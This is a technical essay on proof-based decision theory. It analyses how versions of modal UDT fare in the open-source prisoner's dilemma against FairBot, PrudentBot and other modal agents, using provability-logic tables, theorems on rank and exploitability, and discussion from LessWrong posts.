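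The reply about easy problems is the least convincing. A player's move in this game depends on one entry in the table, and it isn't clear why a disagreement about some unrelated problem should matter. *Notes on can you control the past* similarly observes that cooperation requires a second instance of one's decision algorithm, which is "notably smaller than your entire mind". Someone who makes the same choice in one limited problem is much easier to find than someone who is the same in every respect. A commenter on the essay also thought that it took the rules for drawing these algorithms in a diagram too seriously, and that such diagrams are practical models which different agents may reasonably draw differently.

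The essay acknowledges that agents with little computing power might estimate the correlation badly and defect even under its proposal. Two agents that start from simple principles and develop separately towards the ideal theory may not be similar enough to cooperate under either version. The essay also mentions Troll Bridge, a problem where many decision theorists think the version with conditional probabilities gives the wrong answer. It assumes that a reasonable theory should cooperate with a similar opponent, and doesn't offer a neutral standard for judging which version is better.

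The essay's claim that any slight difference in algorithm is a problem doesn't hold for proof-based agents, since modal UDT cooperates with reworded copies of itself and even with some programs that follow different rules. But the concern does apply to differences that affect what PA can prove about the two moves, and these can look just as minor. For example, listing the actions in a different order can change how the agent treats its twin, which an engineer probably wouldn't expect.

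Like the essay's preferred version, modal UDT considers what is true if it cooperates, without holding the opponent's move fixed. But it needs "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" to hold at every level its proof system covers. A single exception at a level where PA is inconsistent makes the statement unprovable, whereas a conditional probability could give that exception little weight.

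## What happens against FairBot and PrudentBot?

None of the three versions of modal UDT reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot or with PrudentBot. The lower-bound version ends in mutual defection. The other two cooperate while their opponent defects, which is the worst outcome for them. The results are the same for both opponents:

| Version | Agent's move | FairBot's or PrudentBot's move | Agent's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
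|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect-first | C | D | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperate-first | C | D | 0 | 3 |
| Lower-bound | D | D | 1 | 1 |

As in the earlier matches, these results come from applying the level-by-level method to the programs' rules.

### Why FairBot defects

FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates, so in this match Y is □X. But PA never proves that modal UDT cooperates, whatever the opponent, so □X is false and FairBot defects.

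This holds even for the versions that cooperate. CooperateBot makes the same move but gets a payoff of 2 against FairBot, because PA can prove that CooperateBot cooperates. Two programs that make the same move therefore get different payoffs, so the problem isn't extensional and Fallenstein's optimality theorem doesn't apply to it.

No program can get more than 2 against FairBot, since FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects. If FairBot defects, the agent can get at most 1, by defecting too.

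### Why the defect-first version gets 0

The full table for the defect-first version is:

| Level | □(X or Y) | □(X implies Y) | □(Y implies X) | □(X implies not Y) | Defect-first | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | D | C |
| 1 | true | true | false | true | D | D |
| 2 | false | true | false | true | C | D |
| 3 | false | false | false | true | C | D |
| 4 | false | false | false | true | C | D |

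At level 0 everything is provable, so FairBot cooperates and the agent takes the first action on its list, which is to defect. Because the agent defects there, □X is false at every later level, so FairBot defects from level 1 on. The agent also defects at level 1, because "X or Y" held at level 0, the only lower level.

At level 2 the agent cooperates because of a spurious counterfactual. It defected at both lower levels, so "if I cooperate, FairBot cooperates" has no counterexample there. But when the agent cooperates at level 2, FairBot defects, which makes the statement false.

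From level 3 on, the only useful statement the agent can still prove is "if I cooperate, FairBot defects", so cooperating yields 0. The agent has found no proof for any better outcome, so it takes the action that provably leads to the worst one. The statement isn't spurious, because the agent does cooperate and get 0.

The agent would have defected if it had found a proof that defecting yields 1. This requires PA to prove "Y implies X", which says that FairBot defects if the agent does. But the implication fails at level 0, where the agent defects and FairBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the agent cooperates. FairBot would then cooperate even if the agent defected, and defecting would yield 3. PA can't rule this case out, so it can't prove that defecting yields 1.

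PA does prove that defecting yields at least 1, but only the lower-bound version looks for proofs of that kind.

### The cooperate-first version starts out cooperating

The cooperate-first version also gets 0, though it and FairBot both cooperate at level 0:

| Level | □(not X) | □(X or Y) | □(X implies Y) | □(Y implies X) | Cooperate-first | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | C | C |
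| 1 | false | true | true | true | D | C |
| 2 | false | true | true | false | D | D |
| 3 | false | false | true | false | C | D |
| 4 | false | false | false | false | C | D |

Two FairBots also start this way, and they go on cooperating forever because FairBot cooperates at a given level if and only if its opponent cooperated at every level below. The cooperate-first version defects at level 1. FairBot cooperated at level 0, so "X or Y" counts as provable, which the agent takes to mean that it can defect and get 3. FairBot still cooperates at level 1, because the agent cooperated at level 0, but it defects from level 2 on.

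At level 3 the agent cooperates because of the same spurious counterfactual as before. After that, none of its checks succeeds, and it cooperates by default. The defect-first version gets 0 because it has proved that cooperating yields 0, whereas the cooperate-first version gets 0 because it has proved nothing useful about either action.

### A published run of the same problem

You can check the tables by hand, but it is easy to make mistakes. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) describes a Haskell program that calculates the moves of any two players defined in provability logic. Fallenstein and Soares later added modal UDT to it and ran it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the million-dollar box exactly when PA proves that the agent will take only that box.

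This version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the match against FairBot. Taking one box corresponds to cooperating, and the predictor follows FairBot's rule. According to the program's output, modal UDT takes its default action, whichever that is. Fallenstein and Soares had earlier derived a different result on a whiteboard. After seeing the output, they rechecked their proof and found an error.

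The cooperate-first table agrees with the program. None of the agent's checks succeeds by level 4, so it plays its default and gets 0. It would get 1 if its default were D. But an agent that checks defection first cooperates whatever its default is, because it finds the proof that cooperating yields 0 before it reaches the default.

A commenter on *If proofs of one-boxing and two-boxing are both valid* expected a UDT agent to take both boxes when the predictor searches for proofs. That is right for only some versions, but the million dollars is missing in all of them. The commenter also thought that an agent must search for "one-sided proofs only" to cooperate as FairBot does. FairBot's search is one-sided because it looks only for a reason to cooperate.

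### Getting 1 instead of 0

The defect-first version avoids the payoff of 0 if it searches for proofs in PA+1 while FairBot still uses PA. The agent then ignores level 0, the only level where it defects and FairBot cooperates.

| Level | Defect-first, using PA+1 | Because it proves | FairBot, using PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | everything | C |
| 1 | D | everything | D |
| 2 | C | X implies Y | D |
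| 3 on | D | Y implies X | D |

The agent can now prove that defecting yields 1, so it defects. It gains a point, but the two programs still don't cooperate, because the agent's defection at level 0 makes FairBot defect.

Newcomb's problem has a similar difficulty, called "agent simulates predictor". An agent that can work out the prediction treats the contents of the boxes as fixed and takes both. A predictor that foresees this leaves the second box empty. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* considers two cases, one where the agent has more computing power and the predictor has stronger axioms, and one where these advantages are swapped. A proof-based UDT agent takes one box for the right reasons in one of these cases and takes both in the other. Against FairBot, the agent using PA+1 is likewise hurt by knowing the prediction. It proves in PA+1 that FairBot defects, so it defects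 as well.

This works only if the agent's proof system is stronger than FairBot's. If both use PA+1, FairBot also cooperates at level 1, where everything still counts as provable for it. The agent defects at that level and this time takes the level into account, so "Y implies X" is again unprovable and the agent gets 0.

A stronger system doesn't help the cooperate-first version. With PA+1, the moves are CC, CC, DC, DD and then CD forever. FairBot keeps cooperating until one level after the agent's first defection. An agent using PA+n first defects at level n+1, which it can't ignore, so there is always a level it must consider where it defects and FairBot cooperates.

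*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes escalating modal UDT, an agent that uses a stronger proof system for each new search. It gets a payoff of 1 against FairBot whichever action is listed first. By the time it searches for a proof that defecting yields 1, its system is strong enough to rule out every level where FairBot cooperated.

The lower-bound version gets 1 against FairBot without any extra axioms. Its moves and FairBot's are DC, DD, CD and then DD forever, the same as for the defect-first version using PA+1. At level 3 the agent has no proof that FairBot will cooperate if the agent does, so it defects. It doesn't need to prove whether defecting yields 1 or 3, because both are at least 1.

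### One line away from FairBot

The lower-bound version differs from FairBot by one check, which makes it defect if PA proves "X or Y". Without that check, the program would cooperate exactly when PA proves "X implies Y".

This shortened program is equivalent to FairBot, because both cooperate at a level exactly when the opponent has cooperated at every lower level. While the opponent has done so, "X implies Y" has held at all of those levels, and the program cooperates. At the first level where the opponent defects, the program still cooperates, so "X implies Y" fails there and the program defects at every higher level.

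*Is there only one FairBot?* finds that two other conditions, one given by Slepnev and one by James Payor, are equivalent to FairBot's. Some programs choose their move based only on what is provable about the opponent's move against them, without reference to third parties such as DefectBot. The post suggests that perhaps every such program is FairBot if it is unexploitable and cooperates with itself.

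The lower-bound version is a counterexample, as long as cooperation with itself needn't be provable in PA. It meets both conditions but, unlike FairBot, it defects against CooperateBot.

The missing check makes the lower-bound version defect against CooperateBot, but it also prevents PA from proving that the lower-bound version cooperates with anyone. That version cooperates only if its search for a proof of "X or Y" fails, and PA can't prove that any search for a PA proof fails, since that would prove PA's own consistency.

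Other designs have the same problem if they try to exploit their opponent first. In the online discussion of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, a reader suggested that PrudentBot could first look for a proof that it defects while its opponent cooperates. If it found one, it would defect. Otherwise, it would look for a proof that its opponent cooperates. The reply was that this program and FairBot would both defect against each other. To prove that the program cooperates, PA would have to prove that the program's first search fails. Proving a statement incompatible with the one the program is searching for isn't enough, because PA can't prove its own consistency.

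A comment on *Yet More Modal Combat* describes the same result for a program it proposes to call TemptedBot or ExploitBot. If this program's first search and FairBot both use PA, FairBot can't prove that the program reaches its second step, and both defect.

### PrudentBot's two tests

PrudentBot also defects against CooperateBot, so willingness to exploit others can't by itself explain why FairBot defects against an agent. The difference is in how PrudentBot checks whether it can exploit its opponent.

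PrudentBot cooperates only if two proof searches succeed. Its *cooperation test* is the same as FairBot's, and its *DefectBot test* looks for a PA+1 proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA can prove that a search succeeds by producing the proof being searched for. So PA can prove that PrudentBot cooperates, which it can't do for an agent that cooperates only after a search has failed.

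Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. PA can check PA+1's proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PA proves that FairBot passes the DefectBot test. PrudentBot's rule then reduces to FairBot's, and the two cooperate for the same reason two FairBots do. The same argument shows that PrudentBot cooperates with its copy.

PrudentBot's DefectBot test checks how its opponent plays in a different match, against DefectBot, so PA can settle the result without first settling what happens in the present match. Modal UDT instead checks whether its opponent will cooperate in the present match even if the agent defects. FairBot's move depends on the agent's, so the result of this check depends on what the agent does.

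LaVictoire and colleagues emphasise that this kind of cooperation is a Nash equilibrium that requires no prior coordination between the players' designers. The same applies when FairBot plays PrudentBot. Neither ever cooperates with a defector, so no replacement program could get more than 2 against either.

### Modal UDT against PrudentBot

The defect-first version fails both of PrudentBot's tests. Because it cooperates with DefectBot at level 1, it fails the DefectBot test from level 2 on.

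| Level | □X | DefectBot test | Defect-first | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | passed | D | C |
| 1 | false | passed | D | D |
| 2 | false | failed | C | D |
| 3 on | false | failed | C | D |

The moves are the same as against FairBot. PrudentBot already defects by level 1 because the agent has failed the cooperation test. The agent also fails the DefectBot test one level later, but this doesn't change PrudentBot's move. The agent again gets 0, because the only useful thing it can prove is that cooperating yields 0.

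The cooperate-first version passes the DefectBot test at every level, so PrudentBot's move depends only on □X and its rule in this match is the same as FairBot's. The moves are therefore CC, DC, DD and then CD forever, and this version also gets 0.

The lower-bound version fails the DefectBot test, as does the defect-first version. Its match with PrudentBot runs DC, DD, CD and then DD forever. The defect-first version using PA+1 gets this result too.

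A stronger proof system can make PrudentBot's DefectBot test easier to pass. One of PrudentBot's designers wrote in the discussion of the paper that he would probably submit a version that uses PA for the cooperation test and PA+N, for some large N, for the DefectBot test. The stronger system helps because two PrudentBots with different proof systems cooperate only if each one's DefectBot test uses a system that can prove the consistency of the system in the other's cooperation test.

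A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 for its two tests doesn't cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2. The second program cooperates with DefectBot at levels 0 and 1, where everything counts as provable in PA+1, so proving that it defects against DefectBot requires PA+2. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+100 can cooperate with the standard PrudentBot and with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000.

All three versions of modal UDT would pass the DefectBot test if the test used PA+2 or anything stronger. PrudentBot would still defect against them because PA couldn't prove that they cooperate.

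### Whose fault is it?

The commenter who proposed the lower-bound rule in 2013 didn't accept that FairBot's defection was a flaw in the rule. When another reader raised the defection, the commenter answered that one could equally say the program defects against FairBot. On this view, the right move against FairBot is to cooperate if its proof system is consistent and to defect if it is inconsistent, because an inconsistent FairBot is CooperateBot. The program would make the right move in both cases, but FairBot can't prove that its own system is consistent, so it "unfairly punishes you for defecting against inconsistent FairBots".

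This describes level 0 well, since FairBot acts like CooperateBot there and defecting against it yields 3. But giving FairBot the axiom that PA is consistent doesn't solve the problem, so FairBot's ignorance can't be the whole problem. A FairBot using PA+1 ignores level 0 but cooperates at level 1 whatever its opponent does. Modal UDT, still using PA, defects at level 1 because "X or Y" was true at level 0. FairBot therefore defects from level 2 on. With PA+2 the same thing happens one level later, and so on. All three versions get the same payoffs as before.

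The reply to the commenter was that a good decision theory "had better achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot". A third participant asked why this pair should matter when infinitely many pairs of programs reach mutual cooperation in equilibrium. They also argued that FairBots are unstable in a population where programs occasionally mutate. A CooperateBot that appears among FairBots gets 2 from everyone, so nothing stops CooperateBots from spreading. Once there are enough of them, DefectBots can exploit them and take over. PrudentBots would defect against CooperateBots but not against FairBots, so a population of PrudentBots could first drift into one of FairBots. CliqueBots avoid this because they defect against any mutant at once.

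The argument gives a reason to doubt that FairBots would stay common, but Barasz and colleagues care about them for a different reason. They think the programs one might expect to meet either ignore predictions of what others will do, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, or depend on them in a meaningful way, like FairBot and PrudentBot. They are less concerned about doing badly against contrived opponents they don't expect to meet, such as one that rewards agents for cooperating with DefectBot. FairBot has about the simplest rule that makes cooperation depend on a prediction, and the defect-first and cooperate-first versions of modal UDT do worse against it than DefectBot does.

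## Can the agent be changed so that FairBot cooperates with it?

We can change modal UDT so that FairBot cooperates with it, but the changed agent no longer exploits CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that an agent can't both get FairBot to cooperate and exploit CooperateBot unless it also considers how its opponent would treat some third program. The match results below again come from applying the level-by-level method to the programs' rules.

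### Giving up the payoff of 3

The lower-bound version needs the smallest change. Without its first check, it cooperates exactly when PA proves "X implies Y", which makes it equivalent to FairBot. We can also show this without levels:

1. If PA proves Y, it also proves "X implies Y", so the program cooperates whenever FairBot's rule would make it cooperate.
2. Conversely, suppose PA proves "X implies Y". PA can check that proof, and the program's code says to cooperate if there is one, so PA proves X.
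3. From X and "X implies Y", PA proves Y.

FairBot and PrudentBot therefore both cooperate with the reduced program, which gets a payoff of 2 against each. It also gets 2 against CooperateBot, while the lower-bound version gets 3.

The reduced rule is the simplest agent in cousin_it's post, with "my opponent cooperates" as the desired outcome. It omits the search for a payoff of 3, which an agent that valued a payoff of 3 no more than one of 2 would not need. If such an agent searched for lower bounds and listed C first, it would follow exactly the reduced rule. This repair therefore changes the agent's goal. Judged by the new goal, the agent does as well as possible against CooperateBot.

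A reader of the paper by Barasz and colleagues asked about a program that cooperates if PA proves that both players make the same move. This program is equivalent to FairBot, though it looks stricter because CooperateBot's move doesn't depend on anyone else's. As long as the opponent has cooperated at every level, the program has too, so their moves match. At the first level where the opponent defects, the program still cooperates, so their moves differ and the program defects at every later level.

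Another reader suggested the same rule with one addition, that the program defects if PA proves a contradiction. The program then defects at level 0, where CooperateBot cooperates, so PA can't prove that their moves are equal. The program therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets 3. But FairBot also cooperates at level 0, so the program defects against FairBot too, and they get 1 each.

### Other programs like FairBot

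The discussion of *Is there only one FairBot?* gives a partial list of the alternatives. One commenter classified rules by how deeply their □ symbols are nested. Without nesting, a program that considers only its opponent's move can ask whether PA proves Y, whether PA proves "not Y", and whether PA is inconsistent. There are four possible combinations of answers, and so sixteen different rules. Only four of these are unexploitable:

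- always defect;
- cooperate only if PA is inconsistent;
- cooperate if PA is consistent and proves Y;
- cooperate if PA proves Y, which is FairBot's rule.

Only FairBot cooperates with its own copy. A program with the third rule defects at level 0, so at every later level it has no proof that its copy cooperates.

Nesting boxes allows more programs, such as the commenter's example, which cooperates if PA proves that PA proves Y (□□Y). It is unexploitable and cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it reacts one level later than FairBot. It cooperates against DefectBot at levels 0 and 1, so proving that it defects against DefectBot takes PA+2. PrudentBot searches for that proof only in PA+1 and doesn't find it, so the two programs get 1 each. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 has the same problem, as do programs with three or more boxes in front of Y.

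None of these variants is an improvement on FairBot for our purposes, because they all cooperate with CooperateBot too.

### Why a program can't have both

Barasz and colleagues assign each modal agent a *rank*. An agent of rank 0 uses only provable statements about the present match, while an agent of rank 1 can also use provable statements about how its opponent plays against agents of rank 0, and so on. They prove that if PA proves that an agent of rank 0 cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that the agent cooperates with CooperateBot.

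To prove this, let φ(Y) be the formula for the agent's rule, in which Y appears only inside a □. Let F be "the agent cooperates with FairBot" and K be "the agent cooperates with CooperateBot". The symbol ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true.

1. CooperateBot always cooperates, so PA proves K ↔ φ(⊤).
2. FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves F, so PA proves F ↔ φ(□F).
3. Suppose PA proves F. Then PA also proves □F, and therefore □F ↔ ⊤.
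4. PA proves that □F and ⊤ are equivalent, so we can substitute one for the other, and PA proves φ(□F) ↔ φ(⊤).
5. PA therefore proves F ↔ K. Since it proves F, it proves K.

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves F. So if an agent of rank 0 exploits CooperateBot, FairBot defects against it.

The reason is that FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent cooperates, and PA can check proofs. So if FairBot cooperates, PA can prove that it does. PA can also prove that CooperateBot cooperates, and an agent of rank 0 has no other information to tell the two apart.

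The same argument works if FairBot searches for proofs in PA+n, or in any other system that proves only true statements and whose proofs PA can check. In step 3, PA only has to confirm that FairBot's proof exists.

This also helps determine whether TemptedBot, a program from *Yet More Modal Combat*, can cooperate with FairBot. TemptedBot considers only its own match. It first uses a weak proof system to search for a way to exploit its opponent, then a stronger one to search for a reason to cooperate. The post says that TemptedBot cooperates with FairBots whose proof systems are strong enough, but no FairBot's proof system is strong enough if the weak system is PA. If a FairBot had a proof that let it cooperate, PA could confirm that the proof existed, and TemptedBot would defect. The design can work only if the first search is too weak to check a proof that exists. The post also suggests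 limiting the length of proofs in the first search, which could make it weak enough.

### Removing the agent's own move

Modal UDT also has rank 0. The theorem covers rules that mention only the opponent's move, Y, and modal UDT's checks also mention X, but the fixed-point theorem lets us solve for X and get an equivalent formula that mentions only Y.

For the lower-bound version, we can write the solution out:

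> X ↔ (¬□Y and □(¬□Y → Y)).

The agent cooperates if PA does not prove that the opponent cooperates, but does prove the statement "if PA does not prove that the opponent cooperates, then the opponent cooperates."

This follows from the agent's original rules. If PA proves Y, it also proves "X or Y", so the agent defects. If PA doesn't prove Y, there is a first level where the opponent defects. The opponent has cooperated at every level below it, so the agent defects there too, and "X or Y" is unprovable from the next level on. From then on, the agent cooperates for as long as the opponent has cooperated at every level since that first defection. These later levels are exactly those where □Y is false, which gives the second part of the formula.

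The first part of the formula rules out cooperation with FairBot. The agent cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation PA can't prove, and whenever FairBot cooperates, PA can prove that it does.

The other two versions have longer formulas but are also of rank 0. They stay at rank 0 if we add an axiom S written in provability logic without X or Y. The agent then checks □(S → P) instead of □P, so X and Y are still inside a □.

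If S is true, all three versions still defect against CooperateBot. "X or Y" is provable because Y is, so the defect-first and lower-bound versions defect. The cooperate-first version first looks for a proof of "not X". It can't find one, because if it did, it would cooperate, and the enlarged system would have proved something false. So it defects too. By the theorem, FairBot then defects against all three versions, whatever true axiom of this kind we add.

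If we give the cooperate-first version a contradiction as an axiom, it always finds a proof of "not X" and therefore always cooperates. FairBot then cooperates with it, but DefectBot exploits it.

### What PrudentBot gives up

PrudentBot has rank 1, so its formula has a second variable for the opponent's move against DefectBot. This variable is ⊤ for CooperateBot and □⊥ for FairBot, since FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA is inconsistent. PA can't prove ⊤ and □⊥ equivalent, so step 4 of the proof no longer works.

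This makes PrudentBot less general than modal UDT. Someone has to choose DefectBot as the test case and a proof system strong enough for the test. Modal UDT needs only a description of its situation and a ranking of the outcomes, and these don't specify which other program to substitute for the agent. For example, to use PrudentBot's method in Newcomb's problem, we would have to choose another agent whose treatment by the predictor is informative.

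*Yet More Modal Combat* raises a more practical objection. If the players were real computers, an opponent that found DefectBot where it expected PrudentBot might decide that investigating the oddity mattered more than the game. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't affect the formal model, where the test is only what the opponent's program outputs when given DefectBot. For real systems, the commenter suggested considering plausible circumstances in which the opponent really would meet a DefectBot, so that nothing would seem odd to it.

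One reader of the original paper thought of PrudentBot as a program for a particular contest. When other programs inspect your code, you can sometimes do better by submitting something simpler than an optimal decision-maker, because the other programs can cooperate with it more easily. That seems a fair description of how PrudentBot differs from modal UDT.

### Two universes that reward provable actions

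FairBot rewards an agent for provably cooperating, but the agent would prefer to defect against a cooperator. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Marcello Herreshoff, showed that rewarding provable actions causes trouble even without this temptation. In his two universes, an agent chooses between actions a and b, and the outcome is either good or bad:

- In Universe 1, the outcome is good exactly when PA proves that the agent takes a.
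- In Universe 2, the outcome is good exactly when PA proves that the agent takes b.

A program that always takes a succeeds in the first universe, and one that always takes b succeeds in the second. A modal decision theory here is any procedure that, like modal UDT, chooses its action based on which statements about the situation are provable. LaVictoire proved that no modal decision theory succeeds in both universes.

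The proof starts with a lemma that if PA is inconsistent, the procedure takes the same action in both universes. That action is the fixed move that every such procedure makes at level 0.

1. Suppose the procedure succeeds in both universes. Then PA proves that it takes a in Universe 1 and b in Universe 2.
2. PA also proves the lemma. If the two actions differ, then by the lemma PA is consistent.
3. PA has therefore proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem is impossible if PA is consistent.

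Modal UDT succeeds in one of the universes, and the order of its list determines which. If a comes first, the agent takes a at every level in Universe 1 and gets the good outcome. In Universe 2 it also starts with a, so PA can't prove that it takes b. It eventually settles on b but gets the bad outcome.

LaVictoire wrote that he was unhappy with the name "modal UDT" for this reason. He thought the agent fails to do what an updateless decision theory intuitively should, though he conceded that the name was becoming entrenched. An updateless agent is meant to choose its policy by considering how that policy affects predictors. But a predictor that relies on proofs can recognise only the action this agent takes at level 0, and the order of a list fixes that action.

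A reader of Barasz and colleagues' paper had made a similar point with UnfairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects against it. No modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate, because it would have to cooperate with one and defect against the other at level 0. The defect-first and lower-bound versions defect against UnfairBot at every level and get 3. The cooperate-first version cooperates at level 0, so UnfairBot defects from level 1 on and both players end up with 1.

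The cooperate-first version makes the right move at level 0 for FairBot, so LaVictoire's result doesn't explain why FairBot defects against it. FairBot defects because the agent tries to get a payoff of 3 at level 1. The other two versions also do this, and they make the wrong move at level 0 as well.

The two universes might be difficult only because they use PA. In the discussion of *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, a commenter observed that the proof no longer works if the universes use PA+100 instead. The commenter thought an agent could then trivially succeed in both by doing one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails.

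This works if the agent can search for a suitable statement, such as "this is Universe 1". At level 0 the search succeeds in both universes, but from level 1 on it gives the right answer, which is soon enough for PA+100. Modal UDT, however, searches only for statements about its own action and the outcome, and the impossibility remains for such an agent. At levels 0 to 100, everything counts as provable in PA+100, so the outcome is good in both universes whatever the agent does. The agent therefore can't distinguish the universes and takes the same action in both at level 100. Level 100 counts for provability in PA+100, so PA+100 can't prove a in one universe and b in the other.

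### Problems built to defeat a particular agent

Failing at some problem doesn't by itself show that a decision theory is bad, because a problem can be designed to make any theory fail. The LessWrong user drnickbone argued that for any decision theory, there is a "fair" problem where it gets a low reward and a simple alternative gets a high one. Fallenstein turned this argument into a theorem of provability logic.

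The construction behind the "evil" problem against the cooperate-first version works against any modal decision theory. The resulting problem gives the second-best outcome to agents that take the same action as the theory and the best outcome to all others.

The prisoner's dilemma has opponents like this too. Barasz and colleagues note that if two modal agents play differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Their TrollBot cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 1. So no interesting modal agent can do at least as well as every other modal agent against all opponents.

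There are two reasons to think modal UDT's failure against FairBot is more significant than its failures on evil problems. First, FairBot applies one simple rule to everyone, whereas an evil problem contains a description of the theory it is meant to defeat. Second, by Fallenstein's optimality theorem, modal UDT can solve any particular evil problem if we give it a strong enough proof system, but no sound proof system of this kind makes FairBot cooperate with it.

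### Stronger systems for later searches

A stronger proof system does help in some problems where the outcome depends on a prediction. In one of Fallenstein's examples, with payoffs added here, an agent can take a safe action that gives 5 or a risky one that gives 10, or 0 if PA proves that the agent doesn't take it. An agent that took the risky action would get 10, since PA proves only true statements.

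Modal UDT takes the safe action even when the risky one is listed first. It takes the risky action only at level 0, where PA also "proves" that it doesn't, so the only payoff it finds for that action is 0. An agent that has the same list but searches in PA+1 ignores level 0. It takes the risky action at level 1, where the action pays 10, and at every level after that. But if the safe action is listed first, searching in PA+n doesn't help for any n.

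Escalating modal UDT, which strengthens its proof system after each failed search, gets a payoff of 1 against FairBot instead of 0. It can't get 2 because it still has rank 0 and exploits CooperateBot.

LaVictoire had conjectured that this agent would at least do well with a predictor that uses a stronger system, but *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes this with two small universes. In each, the agent lists action α before action β, and β yields 5.

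| Universe | α pays, if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β | α pays, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 10 |

In the first universe, the agent could get 10 only if the predictor wrongly proved that it would take β. PA+100 proves nothing false, so the agent finds no proof that α yields 10 and takes β. But PA+100 can't prove that the agent takes β. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove that the agent takes β, so the agent would find a proof that α yields 10 and take α. The agent takes α up to level 101, so PA+102 is the first system in the sequence that proves it takes β.

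In the second universe, the predictor is right but the agent chooses badly. A program that always takes α gets 10. To take α, the agent must prove that if it does so, PA+100 has no proof that it takes β. That would require proving PA+100 consistent, which the agent's first search can't do because it uses only PA+1, so the agent takes β and gets 5.

### A FairBot that PA can't check

The post suggests a much stronger predictor, one that uses PA plus every true Π₁ statement. These are statements that some mechanical search never succeeds, such as "PA has no proof of a contradiction". The suggestion was meant for predicting modal UDT, but if we give FairBot these axioms, all three versions of the agent cooperate with it. The level-by-level method doesn't cover this FairBot, but we can calculate the result directly:

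1. Modal UDT's move depends on which of its proof searches succeed. FairBot can verify each successful search, and for each failed one it has an axiom stating that the search fails. So if the agent cooperates, FairBot can prove it and cooperates too. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "X implies Y".
2. Suppose PA also proved "X or Y". Then it would prove Y, so FairBot would cooperate. FairBot is unexploitable, so the agent would cooperate as well. But a proof of "X or Y" makes the agent defect, so PA can't have one.
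3. The agent therefore gets past that check and cooperates because PA proves "X implies Y".

The cooperate-first version also looks for a proof of "not X", but it never finds one, because it would cooperate if it did. Each version gets 2 against this FairBot and still gets 3 against CooperateBot.

The theorem about rank 0 doesn't apply, because PA can't check this FairBot's proofs, which may rely on true axioms that PA can't verify. PA may therefore be unable to prove that this FairBot cooperates even when it does, so the agent doesn't mistake it for CooperateBot.

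Here the agent stays the same, but FairBot needs far greater powers. No mechanical procedure can recognise the new axioms. With a halting oracle, FairBot could check any single proof that uses them, but it would need a still more powerful oracle to determine whether such a proof exists.

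## Which programs does the agent exploit, and which exploit it?

All three versions of modal UDT exploit any opponent whose cooperation PA can prove. The lower-bound version is unexploitable, but the other two lose 0 to 3 even to some programs that ignore their opponent. The match results below come from applying the level-by-level method to the programs' rules.

The agent's check for a payoff of 3 succeeds whenever PA proves Y. PA proves only true statements, so the opponent cooperates and the agent gets 3.

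Modal UDT exploits CooperateBot. It also exploits a program that stores the text of modal UDT and cooperates only with that text. PA can verify the comparison of the two texts and prove that the program cooperates, so modal UDT defects. An opponent can reach mutual cooperation with modal UDT only if PA can't prove that the opponent cooperates, and copies of modal UDT meet this condition.

### Why the lower-bound version is safe

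We can prove in three steps that the lower-bound version never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it:

1. Its only rule for cooperating requires a PA proof of "X implies Y".
2. PA proves only true statements, so if there is such a proof, "X implies Y" is true.
3. If the agent cooperates, X is true, so Y is true as well and the opponent cooperates.

This argument assumes nothing about the opponent, so it also covers programs like CliqueBot that aren't modal agents.

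The defect-first exact-outcome version can also cooperate because it has proved that cooperating yields 0, and the cooperate-first exact-outcome version can cooperate without any proof. FairBot and PrudentBot exploit both versions, but much simpler programs can too. One is a disguised defector that cooperates exactly when PA+1 is inconsistent, whoever its opponent is. PA+1 is consistent, so this program always defects, but it cooperates at levels 0 and 1.

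| Level | Defect-first | Cooperate-first | Lower-bound | Disguised defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C | D | C |
| 1 | D | D | D | C |
| 2 | D | D | D | D |
| 3 | C | C | C | D |
| 4 on | C | C | D | D |

The disguised defector gets 3 from both exact-outcome versions, while DefectBot gets only 1, because PA can prove that DefectBot defects but can't prove that the disguised defector does. At level 1 both versions defect while the disguised defector cooperates, so PA can't prove that defecting yields exactly 1. A stronger proof system doesn't help, because if the agent uses PA+n, a program that cooperates exactly when PA+(n+1) is inconsistent exploits both versions in the same way.

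The lower-bound version gets 1, but it cooperates with the defector at level 3, so proving that the agent avoids exploitation in this match requires PA+4. Against a program that keeps up the disguise for more levels, the proof requires a still stronger system. Therefore, no PA+n can prove that the lower-bound version avoids exploitation by every opponent. The argument above can establish this only by assuming that everything PA proves is true.

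FairBot is in the same position. In the discussion of *Is there only one FairBot?*, a participant distinguishes being unexploitable from being provably unexploitable, using the example of a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves Y. PA+1 can't prove that this program defects against DefectBot.

### Are two copies a program equilibrium?

Two lower-bound agents cooperate with each other and get 2 each. This is a program equilibrium, because a player who submitted a different program could get more than 2 only if that program defected while the lower-bound agent cooperated, which never happens.

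The same reasoning applies to any two unexploitable programs that cooperate with each other. The lower-bound version and FairBot are both unexploitable, but they defect against each other and get 1 each. That pair isn't an equilibrium, because either player could get 2 by switching to the other's program.

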